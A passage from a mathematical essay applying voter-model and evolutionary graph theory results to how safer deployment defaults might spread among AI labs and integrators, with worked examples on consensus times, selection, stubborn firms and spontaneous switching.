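The other power-law results have held up well. Sood and colleagues ran simulations for five exponents between 2.1 and 2.9, with 100 networks for each data point and 10 runs on each network, and the times grew as predicted. They also tried networks in which the degrees of neighbours are correlated, contrary to their assumption, and the times differed by less than 15%. Fernley and Hirsch (2026), in *The voter model on the hyperbolic graph*, studied networks whose members are placed in a curved space and linked if they are close to each other. They proved that consensus time grows as N^(2−1/α), where α lies between 1/2 and 1. The degree exponent in these networks is 2α + 1, and putting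 that into the table's formula gives the same rate. The prediction evidently holds there even though links are locally clustered.

These figures are all averages, and individual cases vary widely around them. In simulations of power-law networks, Avena and colleagues found that the mean time to agreement was always above the median and that all the outliers were slow. Among networks of 1,000 members, those whose largest hub had more connections tended to agree sooner.

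### Bottlenecks between groups

Firms may also split into groups whose members mostly watch each other, for instance because the groups work in different countries or languages. Sood and colleagues simulated two groups of 10,000 members each. Each member was linked to everyone in its own group and to a few members of the other, and the two groups started with opposite settings.

With about one cross-link per member, the shares of adopters in the two groups drifted independently. With 100 cross-links per member, the shares converged during the first 100 rounds and then moved together until the whole network agreed after 6,437 rounds. Each result comes from a single run. The formula gives an average of about 13,900 rounds for a network of this size, so the second run was fairly quick.

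The difference comes from how often members look at the other group. With 100 cross-links and about 10,000 links inside the group, each member does so about once every 100 rounds on average. With a single cross-link, the average is about once every 10,000 rounds, and by then chance alone has greatly changed the mix of defaults in each group.

Independent drift in the two groups hardly delays agreement unless links between them are sparse. In *Voter model on the two-clique graph*, Masuda (2014) ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with equal groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members. The average time to agreement stayed close to that of a fully connected network even at about one cross-link per member. Below that, it rose in inverse proportion to the number of cross-links, and with only a handful in the whole network it grew as N². Masuda used the rule that picks links at random, but the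 choice of rule makes little difference here because all members have nearly the same degree.

Gastner and Ishida (2019), in *Voter model on networks partitioned into two cliques of arbitrary sizes*, give an explicit formula for groups that start with opposite settings. If the groups are equal and have X cross-links in total, with X far smaller than N, the average time is

N²/(8X).

Two groups of 50 firms with a single link between them would need 1,250 rounds to reach agreement. With five links they would need about 250, so the first few links between separate groups save a lot of time.

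Removing links between groups can speed up agreement. Gastner and Ishida also simulated a group of 900 members and a group of 100, again with opposite settings at the start. Removing about 98% of the cross-links from the fully connected network cut the average time to agreement by about 76%. In general, agreement was fastest when the number of cross-links grew as N^(3/2), where N is the total number of members. That is far more than one link per member, but its share of all possible links shrinks toward zero as N grows.

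This happens because cross-links give the small group more influence. By their formula, the small group's setting wins about 1% of the time with a single cross-link and 10% of the time when everyone watches everyone. In the network that agrees fastest, it wins only slightly more than 1% of the time. That network agrees quickly because the small group learns of the majority's setting and almost always adopts it. If those 100 members have the safer default, that network is nearly the worst one for safety.

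Yerlanov, Kilpatrick and Rodríguez (2026), in *Modularity, asymmetry, and polarization shape consensus speed in the voter model*, found the same pattern under a rule that lets both members of a pair switch. When groups of 50 and 450 started out opposed, they reached agreement fastest with an intermediate amount of contact between them. When the groups were equal in size, the amount of contact hardly affected the time to agreement unless they were almost cut off from each other.

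### Bounds that hold for any network

Nobody has mapped the links between AI developers well enough to calculate a consensus time, so results that hold for every network are useful. Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues (2012), in *Coalescing Random Walks and Voting on Connected Graphs*, proved one for connected networks with two-way links. It uses the *spectral gap*, a number that is large when a random walk quickly forgets where it started and small when bottlenecks trap the walk in one part of the network. In words, the average consensus time is at most a constant multiple of

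(effective population size + a logarithmic term) / spectral gap.

The logarithmic term is the fourth power of log N. Hubs make the numerator smaller and bottlenecks make the denominator smaller, so the bound covers both effects. In Cooper and colleagues' model, all members update simultaneously and, where necessary, keep their own setting half the time.

In *On the coalescence time of reversible random walks*, Oliveira (2010) proved that the average consensus time is never more than a fixed multiple of the largest hitting time in the network. The *hitting time* between two members is the average time a random walk from one takes to reach the other. The result answered a question that the probabilists Aldous and Fill had posed in the 1990s. Such a multiple exists even though all N trails have to merge, not just two, because most trails merge early. In a fully connected network, two trails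 take about N/2 rounds to meet, and all N take only about N rounds to merge.

Oliveira's bound is loose when a network has hubs. In the imaginary industry, a walk from one integrator takes 192 rounds on average to reach another particular integrator, while agreement takes about 11. Agreement is faster because the trails can meet at a lab and don't have to reach a particular integrator. Cooper and colleagues' bound is better suited to hubs, though with only 100 members its logarithmic term is far larger than the effective population size. Neither bound comes with a usable constant, so both are better for comparing how agreement time grows with size in large networks than for forecasting a number of rounds.

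In the worst case, agreement is very slow. Kanade, Mallmann-Trenn and Sauerwald (2016), in *On coalescence time in graphs*, proved that the consensus time on a connected network with two-way links never grows faster than N³. Cooper and colleagues give an example that reaches this rate, in which a chain of N/2 members connects two dense groups of N/4 members each, though an industry is unlikely to have this structure.

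In practice, links can change, as when an integrator switches supplier. *Temporal Conductance and Bounds on the Voter Model for Dynamic Networks* (2026) studies networks whose links change over time while every member keeps the same degree. It starts from conductance, another measure of bottlenecks, which earlier researchers had used to bound the consensus time on fixed networks.

### Networks with one-way links

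In 2025 Avena and colleagues proposed a formula for the consensus time when links run one way. They consider large random networks in which each member has a given in-degree d⁻ (its followers) and out-degree d⁺ (the members it copies), and the links are otherwise random. If each member starts with the safer default with probability u, the average consensus time is approximately

N × ϑ × [u ln(1/u) + (1 − u) ln(1/(1 − u))].

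This is the formula for the fully connected network with Nϑ in place of N, so Nϑ is the effective population size. The factor ϑ depends only on the degrees:

ϑ = δ / [ ((γ − ρ)/(1 − ρ)) × (1 − (1 − √(1 − ρ))/ρ) + β − 1 ].

Here ρ no longer stands for the share of adopters. With m for the total number of links,

- δ = m/N, the mean degree;
- β = Σ (d⁻)² / m;
- ρ = Σ (d⁻/d⁺) / m;
- γ = Σ ((d⁻)²/d⁺) / m.

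For example, in a large network where everyone copies 4 others and has 4 followers, ϑ is 1.15. If everyone still copies 4 others but 4% of the members have 52 followers each and the rest have 2, the mean number of followers is still 4 but ϑ falls to 0.13. With 10,000 members, the average time from an even split to agreement drops from about 8,000 rounds to about 890.

In power-law networks, the time to agreement grows with N at the same rates as in the table, and the rate depends on how many followers each member has. The number of members each one copies affects only the constant factor. A firm that watches many others therefore does not speed up agreement the way a widely watched firm does.

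In *Meeting, Coalescence and Consensus Time on Random Directed Graphs*, Avena and colleagues had already proved the formula for networks in which no degree exceeds a fixed limit. For power-law networks it remains a conjecture, though simulations support it well. Avena and colleagues tested it on networks of 100 to 3,000 members, with 50 sets of degrees for each size, 20 networks for each set and 10 runs on each network. The predictions matched the average times across the whole range, even for fairly small networks.

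They then tested a stronger claim, the *mean-field* description, in which the whole process behaves like copying in a fully connected population of a different size. It predicts how consensus times scatter around their average and how strongly the weighted share of adopters fluctuates. Both predictions fitted well when the degree distribution had a finite mean (ν above 2 in the table). They failed at ν = 2 and below, because one or a few members then hold a sizeable share of the influence and their individual switches dominate the outcome. The formula for the average time still worked there.

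An industry in which integrators copy labs and labs copy only each other is an extreme case of such concentration and can be solved directly. Starting from an even split, 4 labs that copy one another at random agree after 1.75 rounds on average. Each integrator then needs at most one more turn, and the last of the 96 gets its turn after about 5 further rounds. The industry therefore agrees within about 7 rounds on average, compared with about 11 when labs also copy integrators. With 9,600 integrators, the average rises only to about 12 rounds.

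## When the safer default costs or pays

In the model so far, every firm drops the safer default as readily as the older one. Real defaults differ in how readily firms drop them. Customers complain when a strict content filter blocks harmless requests, so a firm that runs one may reconsider it sooner. A safer file format that also loaded faster would give its users less reason to consider alternatives.

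### Adding an advantage to the copying rule

Sood and colleagues model such a difference by changing only the first step of the copying rule. Users of one setting reconsider less often than users of the other, but whoever reconsiders still copies a random neighbour.

The safer default has a selection advantage s, and r = 1 + s. If a firm with the older setting reconsiders once per round, a firm with the safer default reconsiders 1/r times. That is about 0.95 times per round when s = 0.05, and about 1.05 times when s = −0.05, meaning the safer default puts the firms that use it at a disadvantage. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured s for a deployment default. The rule also keeps s the same however many firms have adopted the safer default, so it does not cover races in which the disadvantage of a setting depends on what competitors do.

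In a fully connected network, the next change is r times as likely to add an adopter as to remove one. The number of adopters, k, therefore no longer keeps its average, but r^(−k) does:

r/(1 + r) × r^(−(k+1)) + 1/(1 + r) × r^(−(k−1)) = r^(−k).

At the end, k is N with probability P and 0 otherwise, so the average final value is P × r^(−N) + (1 − P). Setting this equal to the starting value gives

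P = (1 − r^(−k)) / (1 − r^(−N)).

With 100 firms, a single adopter and s = −0.05, the probability P that the safer default spreads to every firm is 0.00031, or about 1 in 3,200. With s = 0, it would be 1 in 100. Even if half of the firms start with the safer default, the 5% disadvantage means it spreads to all of them only 7% of the time. If it instead has a 5% advantage, it spreads from a single adopter to every firm 4.8% of the time.

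### When chance outweighs merit

With unequal degrees, the quantity to follow is again ω, the degree-weighted share of adopters. Two things now move it. Selection raises ω by sω(1 − ω) per round on average, and chance makes it wander as it would in a fully connected population of N_eff members. Sood and colleagues combine the two into a condition on the fixation probability P as a function of ω:

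ω(1 − ω) × (s P′ + P″/N_eff) = 0.

Here P′ and P″ are the first and second derivatives. The condition makes P″ equal to −s N_eff P′, so the slope of P changes exponentially with ω. Since P must be 0 when nobody has adopted and 1 when everybody has,

P = (1 − e^(−s N_eff ω)) / (1 − e^(−s N_eff)).

This formula is an approximation for small s. It closely matched simulations on a power-law network of 1,000 members at advantages of 1%, 2% and 8%. For the single adopter among 100 fully connected firms with s = −0.05, it gives 0.00035, 11% above the exact value. The error arises because the formula uses s (−0.05) instead of the logarithm of 1 + s (−0.0513), and a large population magnifies the difference.

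When the product s N_eff is much smaller than 1 in size, P is close to ω and the merits of the default hardly matter. When it is much larger than 1 in size, selection dominates. In a fully connected network, a single adopter of a beneficial default then succeeds with probability of about s, however many firms there are. For a costly default, the probability shrinks exponentially as firms are added. In such a network of 200 firms, the default that costs 5% has about a 2 in a million chance of succeeding.

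For an advantage or disadvantage of 5%, the border between the regimes lies at an effective population of about 20. The 100 fully connected firms are well above it, but the imaginary industry of 4 labs and 96 integrators, with two-way links, has an effective population of only 15.36. Selection is too slow there, because a 5% advantage alone would take about 88 rounds to raise the weighted share from 10% to 90%, while chance alone brings the industry from an even split to agreement in about 11 rounds. Adding integrators would not change this, since even 9,600 of them would raise the effective population to only 16.

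### The 4 labs and 96 integrators with a cost

When the safer default puts its adopters at a disadvantage (s = −0.05), the formula gives it a fixation probability of 0.087 if one lab adopts it first and 0.0035 if one integrator does.

These figures can be checked exactly, because the trick with r^(−k) also works for two groups. If i labs and j integrators have adopted, the product x^i y^j keeps its average, where

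x = (4r + 96) / (r(96r + 4)) and y = (96r + 4) / (r(4r + 96)).

The fixation probability is then (1 − x^i y^j) / (1 − x⁴y⁹⁶), which is 0.086 for the lab and 0.0034 for the integrator. The approximation is only about 1% too high here. The table gives exact values for a single first adopter.

| First adopter | s = −0.05 | No advantage | s = +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 fully connected firms | 0.03% | 1% | 4.8% |
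| One lab | 8.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| One integrator | 0.34% | 0.52% | 0.74% |
| A random member of the lab network | 0.67% | 1% | 1.4% |

Hubs weaken selection, so a default that firms drop more readily than the alternative is about 20 times as likely to spread from a random firm to every other firm in the lab network as in the fully connected one. This helps a safer default that annoys customers, but it equally helps a harmful setting that costs its users money, because s measures only how readily firms drop a setting, not how safe it is. If one lab ships a setting that makes break-ins more common and reconsiders it 5% more often as a result, that setting still has an 8.6% chance of becoming the industry standard.

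Hubs also make a beneficial default less likely to spread to every firm if it starts at a random one, cutting the chance from 4.8% to 1.4%. In large networks where selection dominates, Sood and colleagues find that hubs reduce this chance by a factor of μ₁²/μ₂, the same factor by which they reduce the effective population. A random first adopter usually has few links, and better-connected neighbours soon overwrite its setting. If the default starts at a lab instead, the chance is 17%.

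For this industry, who adopts first matters much more than the cost. Removing the cost raises a lab's chance of spreading the safer default from 8.6% to 12.5%, whereas having a lab adopt first instead of an integrator multiplies the chance by 25. In the fully connected network, removing the cost multiplies the chance by about 32, and who adopts first makes no difference.

#### Adopting together

Under pure copying, labs gain no extra influence by adopting the safer default together, but they do when the default puts its adopters at a disadvantage. If 4 labs start with such a default, it has a 40% chance of spreading, compared with 34.5% for four times the chance when one lab starts alone. The joint chance is higher because each adopter makes it less likely that another will return to the older setting by copying before the default has spread. When the default benefits its adopters, the chance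 is 59% if 4 labs start with it, which is less than four times the 17% chance for one lab.

A group's influence is therefore no longer the sum of its members' weights, so a safety organisation can't choose first adopters by scoring each firm separately. An example in *Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process* shows that the best group also depends on the size of the advantage.

#### Who bears the cost

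The cost may fall on only some firms. *Maximizing the Probability of Fixation in the Positional Voter Model* (2022) studies a model in which only a chosen subset of members favours the new state, and examines which choice of members makes that state most likely to take over.

Suppose one lab in the imaginary industry adopts first and, as before, adopters that bear the cost reconsider about 5% more often. If only the 4 labs bear the cost, the default has a 10.3% chance of ending up everywhere. If only the 96 integrators bear it, the chance is 10.6%. A subsidy that removed the cost for the 4 labs would therefore raise the chance slightly more than one that removed it for the 96 integrators. But the labs' subsidy might cost more, if a lab loses far more revenue than an integrator does.

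#### One-way links

If labs copy only each other, a 5% advantage or disadvantage makes little difference. One lab's adoption succeeds 25% of the time when the safer default has neither, 23.1% with a 5% disadvantage and 26.9% with a 5% advantage. Only the 4 labs decide the outcome, and in such a small group chance matters much more than a 5% difference. A single lab that copies nobody and that everyone else copies is still certain to spread its setting, however large the disadvantage.

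### Amplifiers and suppressors of selection

Biologists have studied the same question for gene variants. They call a network an *amplifier of selection* if, compared with a fully connected population of the same size, it raises the fixation probability of an advantageous variant and lowers that of a disadvantageous one. A *suppressor of selection* does the reverse. The usual definitions assume the variant first appears in a random member. By these definitions, the imaginary industry is a suppressor under copying.

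Under the push rule, the same industry amplifies selection. In Sood and colleagues' version with selection, developers using the better setting get more turns to push. A beneficial default with s = 0.05 that starts at a randomly chosen developer has an 8.6% chance of spreading to every developer, compared with 1.4% under copying.

The difference is sharpest on a star network. The table gives the chances for a star of 100 members and a random first adopter. Without an advantage, the chance is 1% in every row.

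| Network and rule | s = −0.05 | s = +0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.03% | 4.8% |
| Star, copying | 0.93% | 1.07% |
| Star, pushing | 0.0005% | 9.1% |

Under copying, the star's effective population is only about 4, so the outcome is mostly luck.

Under pushing, the hub has almost no influence. A setting that starts at an outer member must first reach the hub, which must then pass it on before another outer member overwrites it. An advantage helps at both steps, so in a large star an advantage of r acts like r², and a 5% advantage acts like one of about 10%. A disadvantage also counts twice, and a default that has one almost never survives.

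Biologists call the push rule Birth-death updating and the copying rule death-Birth updating, with a capital letter for the step at which fitness counts. Their death-Birth rule differs slightly from Sood and colleagues' rule in that all members give up their state equally often, and fitter neighbours are more likely to fill the gap. For firms, a costly default would then be harder to spread to others, while under Sood and colleagues' rule it is harder to keep. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, count as many as eight rules that differ in the order of the steps and in where selection acts. On the star, the step at which selection acts makes little difference. A formula for death-Birth updating gives 0.95% and 1.05%, compared with 0.93% and 1.07% in the table.

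#### How general the reversal is

The reversal also occurs in networks less extreme than the star. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015) found in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics* that, for a mutant in a random position, almost all small random networks amplify selection under Birth-death updating and suppress it under death-Birth updating.

Their search, which covered thousands of random networks of up to 14 members, found no amplifiers under death-Birth updating. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, later found transient amplifiers, which boost only advantages up to a certain size. In the other work, fixation probabilities under Birth-death updating approach those of a fully connected population as random networks grow, whereas the star keeps its effect at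 any size. The reversal therefore seems most relevant to industries with a few dominant hubs, such as AI.

#### Mixtures of copying and pushing

Real firms may do some copying and some pushing. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025) examines a model that includes both. A neighbour's offspring can replace a member that has died of natural causes or displace one that is still alive. Natural death corresponds to copying and displacement to pushing. For a firm, the natural death rate would be how often it reviews a setting unprompted.

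The star amplifies selection when nobody dies naturally, but becomes a suppressor as the natural death rate rises. Dew and Overton show that in large stars with N members, this happens before the death rate reaches about 1/√N, when ordinary members reproduce at a rate of 1. That threshold is 0.1 for 100 members and 0.01 for 10,000, so in a large industry very few unprompted reviews would make the star a suppressor. Their proof is for large populations, but their simulations of stars with 4 to 50 members also fitted the bound. Their model also lets members replace themselves, which a basic voter model does not.

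If even a small share of updates happen by copying, no network can amplify advantages of every size. In *Mixed updating in structured populations* (2025), Brewster, Huang and colleagues credit this result to Tkadlec and colleagues, who also proved that amplification has an upper limit under pure death-Birth updating. A regulator therefore can't count on the network to favor the better default if firms mostly copy.

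### Better odds take longer

An amplifier makes a beneficial safer default more likely to take over, but it also makes the takeover slower. In *Fixation location in structured populations*, Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026) calculated both effects for networks of 100 members in two groups, linked in the same way as the labs and integrators. They used the push rule and a very large advantage, r = 2, which gives the better variant twice as many turns.

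| Members in the smaller group | Amplification | Chance of fixation | Updates until fixation | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 50% | 1,335 | 13 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 58% | 3,186 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 65% | 7,001 | 70 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 74% | 77,269 | 773 |

Amplification is the fixation probability divided by that of a fully connected population, which is 50% here. The times are averages over the runs that end in fixation. The star in the last row raises the chance of success by about half but makes success take 58 times as long. If a round lasts three months, 13 rounds take about three years and 773 rounds take nearly two centuries.

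Much of the delay comes from holdouts. An outer member of the star changes its setting only when the hub gets a turn and happens to pick it from the 99 outer members. When only one outer member still has the old variant, converting it takes about 9,850 updates on average, or nearly 100 rounds. In the network with two equal groups, converting the last holdout takes about one round.

Under copying, hubs have the opposite effects, so the lab network settles quickly and a setting's drawbacks do little to change whether it spreads. If the safer default puts the labs that use it at a disadvantage, its supporters may prefer that network. If it is clearly better for those labs, a network with more equal degrees allows more time for its benefits to show, unless a lab is willing to go first.

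### Evidence on which order fits firms

A little pushing changes the results a lot, even when neither setting has an advantage. If c is the share of updates in which a member copies, and the rest are pushes, then a formula in *Mixed updating in structured populations* makes a lab's fixation probability

(96c + 4(1 − c)) / (4c + 96(1 − c))

times that of an integrator. The ratio is 24 under pure copying, but at c = 0.9 it is only 6.6, and the lab's chance drops from 12.5% to 5.4%. At c = 0.5, every member has the same chance of 1%. On any connected network with two-way links, an even mixture makes all members equally influential. To know how much a lab's adoption matters, we therefore need to know how firms come to change their settings, at least roughly.

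The most direct evidence would be a record of what prompted each change. An engineer at an integrator might review the firm's filters and copy what a lab does. Or a supplier's account manager might persuade the integrator to switch, which is closer to pushing. Changelogs, support tickets and interviews could distinguish the two cases. Dew and Overton doubt that experiments on living populations can measure an update rule. Firms are easier to study because their staff can explain why they changed a setting, though they may not remember or may prefer to give a flattering reason.

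How often members change settings would also help distinguish pushing from copying. Brewster, Lippner and colleagues define a member's *temperature* as how often its neighbours overwrite it under pushing, which is the sum of 1/degree across those neighbours. In the imaginary industry, a lab's temperature is the 24 overwrites per round found earlier, and an integrator's is 1/24. If neither setting has an advantage, neighbours would therefore overwrite a lab's setting 576 times as often as an integrator's. Under copying, labs and integrators reconsider equally often. If labs switched settings only slightly more often than integrators, that would count strongly against pure pushing, but it would not establish copying, since labs also change settings when they release new models.

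The overall success rate of new defaults is much less informative. A setting that has no advantage and starts at a random member has a success rate of 1/N on every network with two-way links, for every mixture of the two rules. Researchers would have to compare many defaults that started at labs with many that started at integrators. Brewster and colleagues call estimating the mixture from such data speculative. It requires a known network and measured fixation probabilities or times, and even those may not identify a single mixture. On some networks, a member's chance of success rises and then falls as the share of copying grows, so two different mixtures produce the same success rate.

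Recording which firm gives up the older setting last may be more useful. Brewster, Lippner and colleagues tried to distinguish two seven-member networks that had nearly the same fixation probabilities and times. By watching two members and noting which held out longer, an observer could identify the right network with 95% confidence after 6 completed takeovers. An observer who knew only the fixation times needed about 25,000 takeovers, and one who knew only whether each attempt succeeded needed about 560,000 attempts. The AI industry could plausibly produce six completed takeovers, but the test assumed pushing and compared networks, so someone would still have to adapt it to compare update rules.

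## Developers who never switch and developers who switch on their own

In the model so far, any firm may change its setting, and it does so only by copying another firm. Real firms break both rules. Hugging Face wrote safetensors and is unlikely to return to pickle because a neighbour uses it. An integrator whose engineers have left may keep an old filter threshold for good. Other firms change a setting after running their own tests or suffering a break-in, without copying anyone. A few such firms can stop an industry from ever agreeing.

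### When only one side is fixed

A *fixed adopter* never changes its setting, whether that is the safer default or the older one. If every fixed adopter uses the safer default, all developers in a connected network with two-way links always end up using it. As with a lab that copies nobody, this happens because every backward trail eventually reaches a fixed adopter and stops there. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) notes this result for a single fixed adopter.

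In a fully connected network of 100 firms, an ordinary first adopter has a 1% chance of converting everyone, while one that never switches always does, though this can take a long time. With k trails still running, the next one to merge or stop takes 99/k² rounds on average. Summing these times from k = 99 to k = 1 gives an average of 162 rounds, or about 40 years of quarterly reviews.

How long integrators keep the older setting depends heavily on whether the developer that never switches is a lab or an integrator. In the imaginary industry of 4 labs and 96 integrators, with two-way links, suppose one lab always uses the safer default and everyone else starts with the older setting. An integrator spends an average of 7 rounds, or less than two years, with the older setting. If the developer that never switches is an integrator instead, the average for each of the other integrators is 192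 rounds, or 48 years.

The same argument applies to a developer that never adopts the safer default. One integrator that never updates its filters would eventually bring the other 99 firms back to the old default if all of them were willing to switch back. This would take 192 rounds, so it is hardly a practical worry, but a lab that refused to switch would be.

### When both sides are fixed

With fixed adopters on both sides, agreement is impossible and the shares fluctuate forever. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, worked out the fully connected case. A trail there is equally likely to reach any of the fixed adopters first. If Z₁ firms are fixed on the safer default and Z₀ on the older setting, the long-run mean share of the safer default is

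Z₁ / (Z₁ + Z₀).

The formula for the mean share doesn't depend on the number of ordinary firms or their starting settings. In one case with 1,000 members, 162 were fixed on one state and 18 on the other, so the formula gives a mean share of 90% for the first state. The simulations matched the equations.

The size of the fluctuations in adoption depends on how many developers never switch, and hardly at all on how many others there are. With one such developer on each side, every adoption share from 0% to 100% is equally likely in the long run, whether the industry has a hundred developers or a million. With 16 on each side of a large industry, the share has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points around one half. In general, the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√Z, where Z is the number on each side who never switch. A survey that finds 90% adoption is therefore weak evidence of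 the long-run average if only one or two developers on each side never switch.

Mobilia and colleagues also studied a ring. A stretch between two fixed adopters with the same setting freezes in that setting. If the two adopters have opposite settings, a single boundary between the settings wanders back and forth along the stretch.

### One fixed lab against several fixed integrators

On any other network, a firm's long-run chance of using the safer default is the chance that its backward walk reaches a safe fixed adopter before an unsafe one. For a firm that can switch, this chance is the average of its neighbours' chances. *Opinion control in complex networks* (Masuda, 2014) writes these averages as a set of linear equations with one unknown per firm. *Opinion fluctuations and persistent disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues) applies the same walk to beliefs that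 vary by degree instead of taking one of two values.

Suppose one lab in the imaginary industry is fixed on the safer default and m integrators are fixed on the older setting. A walk from an integrator that can switch steps to the fixed lab with probability 1/4. Otherwise it steps to one of the other labs, and from there to a fixed integrator with probability m/96. In each pair of steps it therefore stops at the safe lab with probability 1/4, which is 32/128, and at a fixed integrator with probability 3/4 × m/96, which is m/128. The long-run mean share among integrators that can switch is

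32 / (32 + m).

| Integrators fixed on the older setting | Mean share, one fixed safe lab | Mean share, one fixed safe firm, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 86% | 17% |
| 16 | 67% | 6% |
| 32 | 50% | 3% |

One lab balances 32 fixed integrators, although its influence weight is only 24 times that of an integrator. The number is higher than 24 because the lab stops a quarter of the walks before they can reach a fixed integrator.

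Outcomes vary widely around the averages. With five fixed integrators, the share among the other 91 has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, calculated by following pairs of walks. Most of this variation comes from the three labs that can switch, since many integrators switch when one of them does.

If five integrators are fixed on the safer default and one lab is fixed on the older setting, the safer default's mean share falls to 14%. If labs copy only each other, fixed integrators have no influence, so a lab fixed on the safer default converts every firm that can switch. The result changes little if labs copy a random integrator on one turn in twenty. With five fixed integrators, the others still use the safer default 99.4% of the time.

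#### Making a hub immovable or only talking to it

Masuda's fixed adopters are outsiders, such as a political party, that become one more neighbour for each member they reach. Suppose that in a large star network, a supporter of the safer default reaches the hub and an opponent reaches one outer member. The safer default then has a long-run share of two thirds. Reaching the best-connected firm gives only this modest advantage because the hub still copies outer members on nearly all its turns. If the hub itself became fixed on the safer default, every outer member that copies only the hub would end up with it too. A safety organisation should therefore value a lab's binding commitment far more than access to its staff.

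On larger networks, Masuda found that targeting hubs usually worked well, but a computer search for the best targets did better, especially when links ran one way. In a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, several people with few links were better targets than the biggest hub.

Some firms resist switching but can still be moved. Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues (2020), in *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model*, model this resistance as a fixed probability of refusing to copy the new state, and study where an outside organisation should spend a limited budget. Suppose a fifth of the firms in a large, fully connected industry resist. If the organisation has a tenth as much weight with the average firm as all the firm's peers together, it should favour the resisters unless they refuse more than 56% of the time, and favour the other firms above that threshold.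 With only a fiftieth as much weight, the threshold falls to 17%. On networks with hubs, an organisation with a large budget should spend most of it on the hubs, while one with a small budget facing stubborn resisters does better to target poorly connected firms.

### Firms that switch without copying

Noise is any change of setting that doesn't come from copying a neighbour. A firm's own test results, a new head of security or a mistake can cause it.

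*Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (Kirman, 1993) explains why ants offered two identical food sources mostly crowded around one of them, then after a while turned to the other. People choosing between restaurants had done the same. In Kirman's model, an ant usually follows another ant but occasionally switches on its own, which is called noise, and these two rules are enough to produce both the crowding and the sudden reversals. Granovsky and Madras (1995), in *The noisy voter model*, added spontaneous switching to the voter model on a network and derived exact formulas from the backward walks.

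The noisy rule adds one parameter, a, which is the average number of times per round that a firm switches on its own, whichever setting it has. Each firm also still copies a random neighbour once per round on average. Agreement is no longer permanent, because a firm can reintroduce the losing setting at any time.

Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, describe what happens on a fully connected network on either side of a threshold at

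a = 1/N.

When developers switch on their own at a rate below the threshold, the industry spends most of its time near full adoption or near none, with occasional reversals like those of the ants. Above the threshold, an even split is most likely. At the threshold, every level of adoption is equally likely.

So an industry of any size reaches the threshold with one unprompted switch per round across all its firms. With 100 firms and quarterly reviews, each firm would have to change its setting unprompted only once every 25 years. Anthropic changed the default permission mode in Claude Code within months, after its own tests. If other firms are similar, a fully connected industry would be well above the threshold, and a long period of near-agreement there would need an explanation other than copying.

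On a fully connected network, noise and fixed adopters add together in the formula for long-run shares, as Kononovicius explains in *Boundary conditions and zealotry in the noisy voter model*. A switching rate of *a* has the same effect as about *aN* fixed adopters on each side. This explains the threshold, because every share is equally likely when there is one fixed adopter on each side, and the switching rate at the threshold has the same effect.

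#### What hubs do to the threshold

When degrees vary, Carro and colleagues find that the threshold rises to

a = (1/N) × (1 + variance of degree / squared mean degree).

The right-hand side equals 1/N_eff, so the effective population size that sets the consensus time also sets the tolerance for noise. In simulations with 2,500 members and an average of 8 links each, the threshold was almost three times as high when every member had either 4 or 50 links as in a random network where members had fairly similar numbers of links. The formula somewhat overestimated the thresholds but predicted the trend correctly.

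For the imaginary industry, the formula gives a threshold of 6.5% per round, compared with 1% for 100 fully connected firms. Solving the equations for pairs of firms with the same criterion gives 6.2%. The lab network therefore tends to stay near agreement at rates of unprompted switching up to about six times as high. This makes a default more durable once the labs share it, whether it is safe or unsafe.

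The backward walks show why the threshold depends on how long two trails take to meet. With noise, a trail ends at the last firm that made its own choice, and two firms have the same setting through copying only if their trails meet before either one ends. Pymar and Rivera (2024), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the noisy voter model density process*, proved that the threshold is of order 1/N on several well-connected families of networks. On a ring, where trails take much longer to meet, it is only of order 1/N². Pymar and Rivera conjecture that the link to meeting times holds generally, but they exclude networks in which a few members hold a fixed share of the influence, as in a star. That also excludes an industry with four dominant labs, so the direct calculation is the safer guide there.

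Carro and colleagues suggest that an observer could detect hubs from the total number of adopters alone. If all firms have the same number of links, the total's correlation with its own past fades at a constant rate. If some firms have more links than others, it fades more slowly at first and then settles at that rate. The method would be useful in an industry whose links nobody has mapped, but their simulations ran for 200,000 time steps, and firms that review settings every quarter go through only 40 rounds in a decade.

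### When noise favours one setting

Unprompted switches need not be balanced. Suppose firms with the older setting move to the safer default at rate a₁, and firms with the safer default move back at rate a₀. Copying leaves the average of ω, the degree-weighted share of adopters, unchanged. Only noise can move it, by a₁(1 − ω) − a₀ω per round, so the average after t rounds is

p + (ω₀ − p) × e^(−(a₁ + a₀)t), where p = a₁/(a₁ + a₀)

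and ω₀ is the starting value. The first adopters appear only in ω₀, and their effect dies away. The network's shape affects how they are weighted at the start but has no effect on p.

Suppose that each round, 3% of the firms with the older setting adopt the safer default unprompted and 1% of adopters go back. The long-run average of ω is then 75%. If one lab in the imaginary industry adopts first, ω starts at 12.5%, and after 17 rounds its average has risen about halfway to 75%, reaching about 44%. Without that first adoption it would have reached about 37%, so most of the rise doesn't depend on who went first. Under pure copying, the same lab's adoption would have given the safer default a 12.5% chance of ever taking over.

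Dividing both rates by 100 would leave the long-run average at 75% but put the industry below the threshold. It would then spend about three quarters of its time near full adoption and a quarter near none. In a large, fully connected network, the share of adopters varies much less at the original, higher rates.

Position matters again if different firms lean in different directions. *The noisy voter-exclusion process* (Jung) allows for this by giving each member its own rates. Suppose the 4 labs move only towards the safer default on their own and the 96 integrators move only towards the older setting, both at 4% per round. The safer default's long-run share is then 51% among labs and 49% among integrators, so four labs that keep choosing the safer default on the evidence can roughly offset 96 customers that keep drifting towards the older setting.

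### Three ways to model a legal requirement

A law can enter the model in several ways, and the choice changes the forecast.

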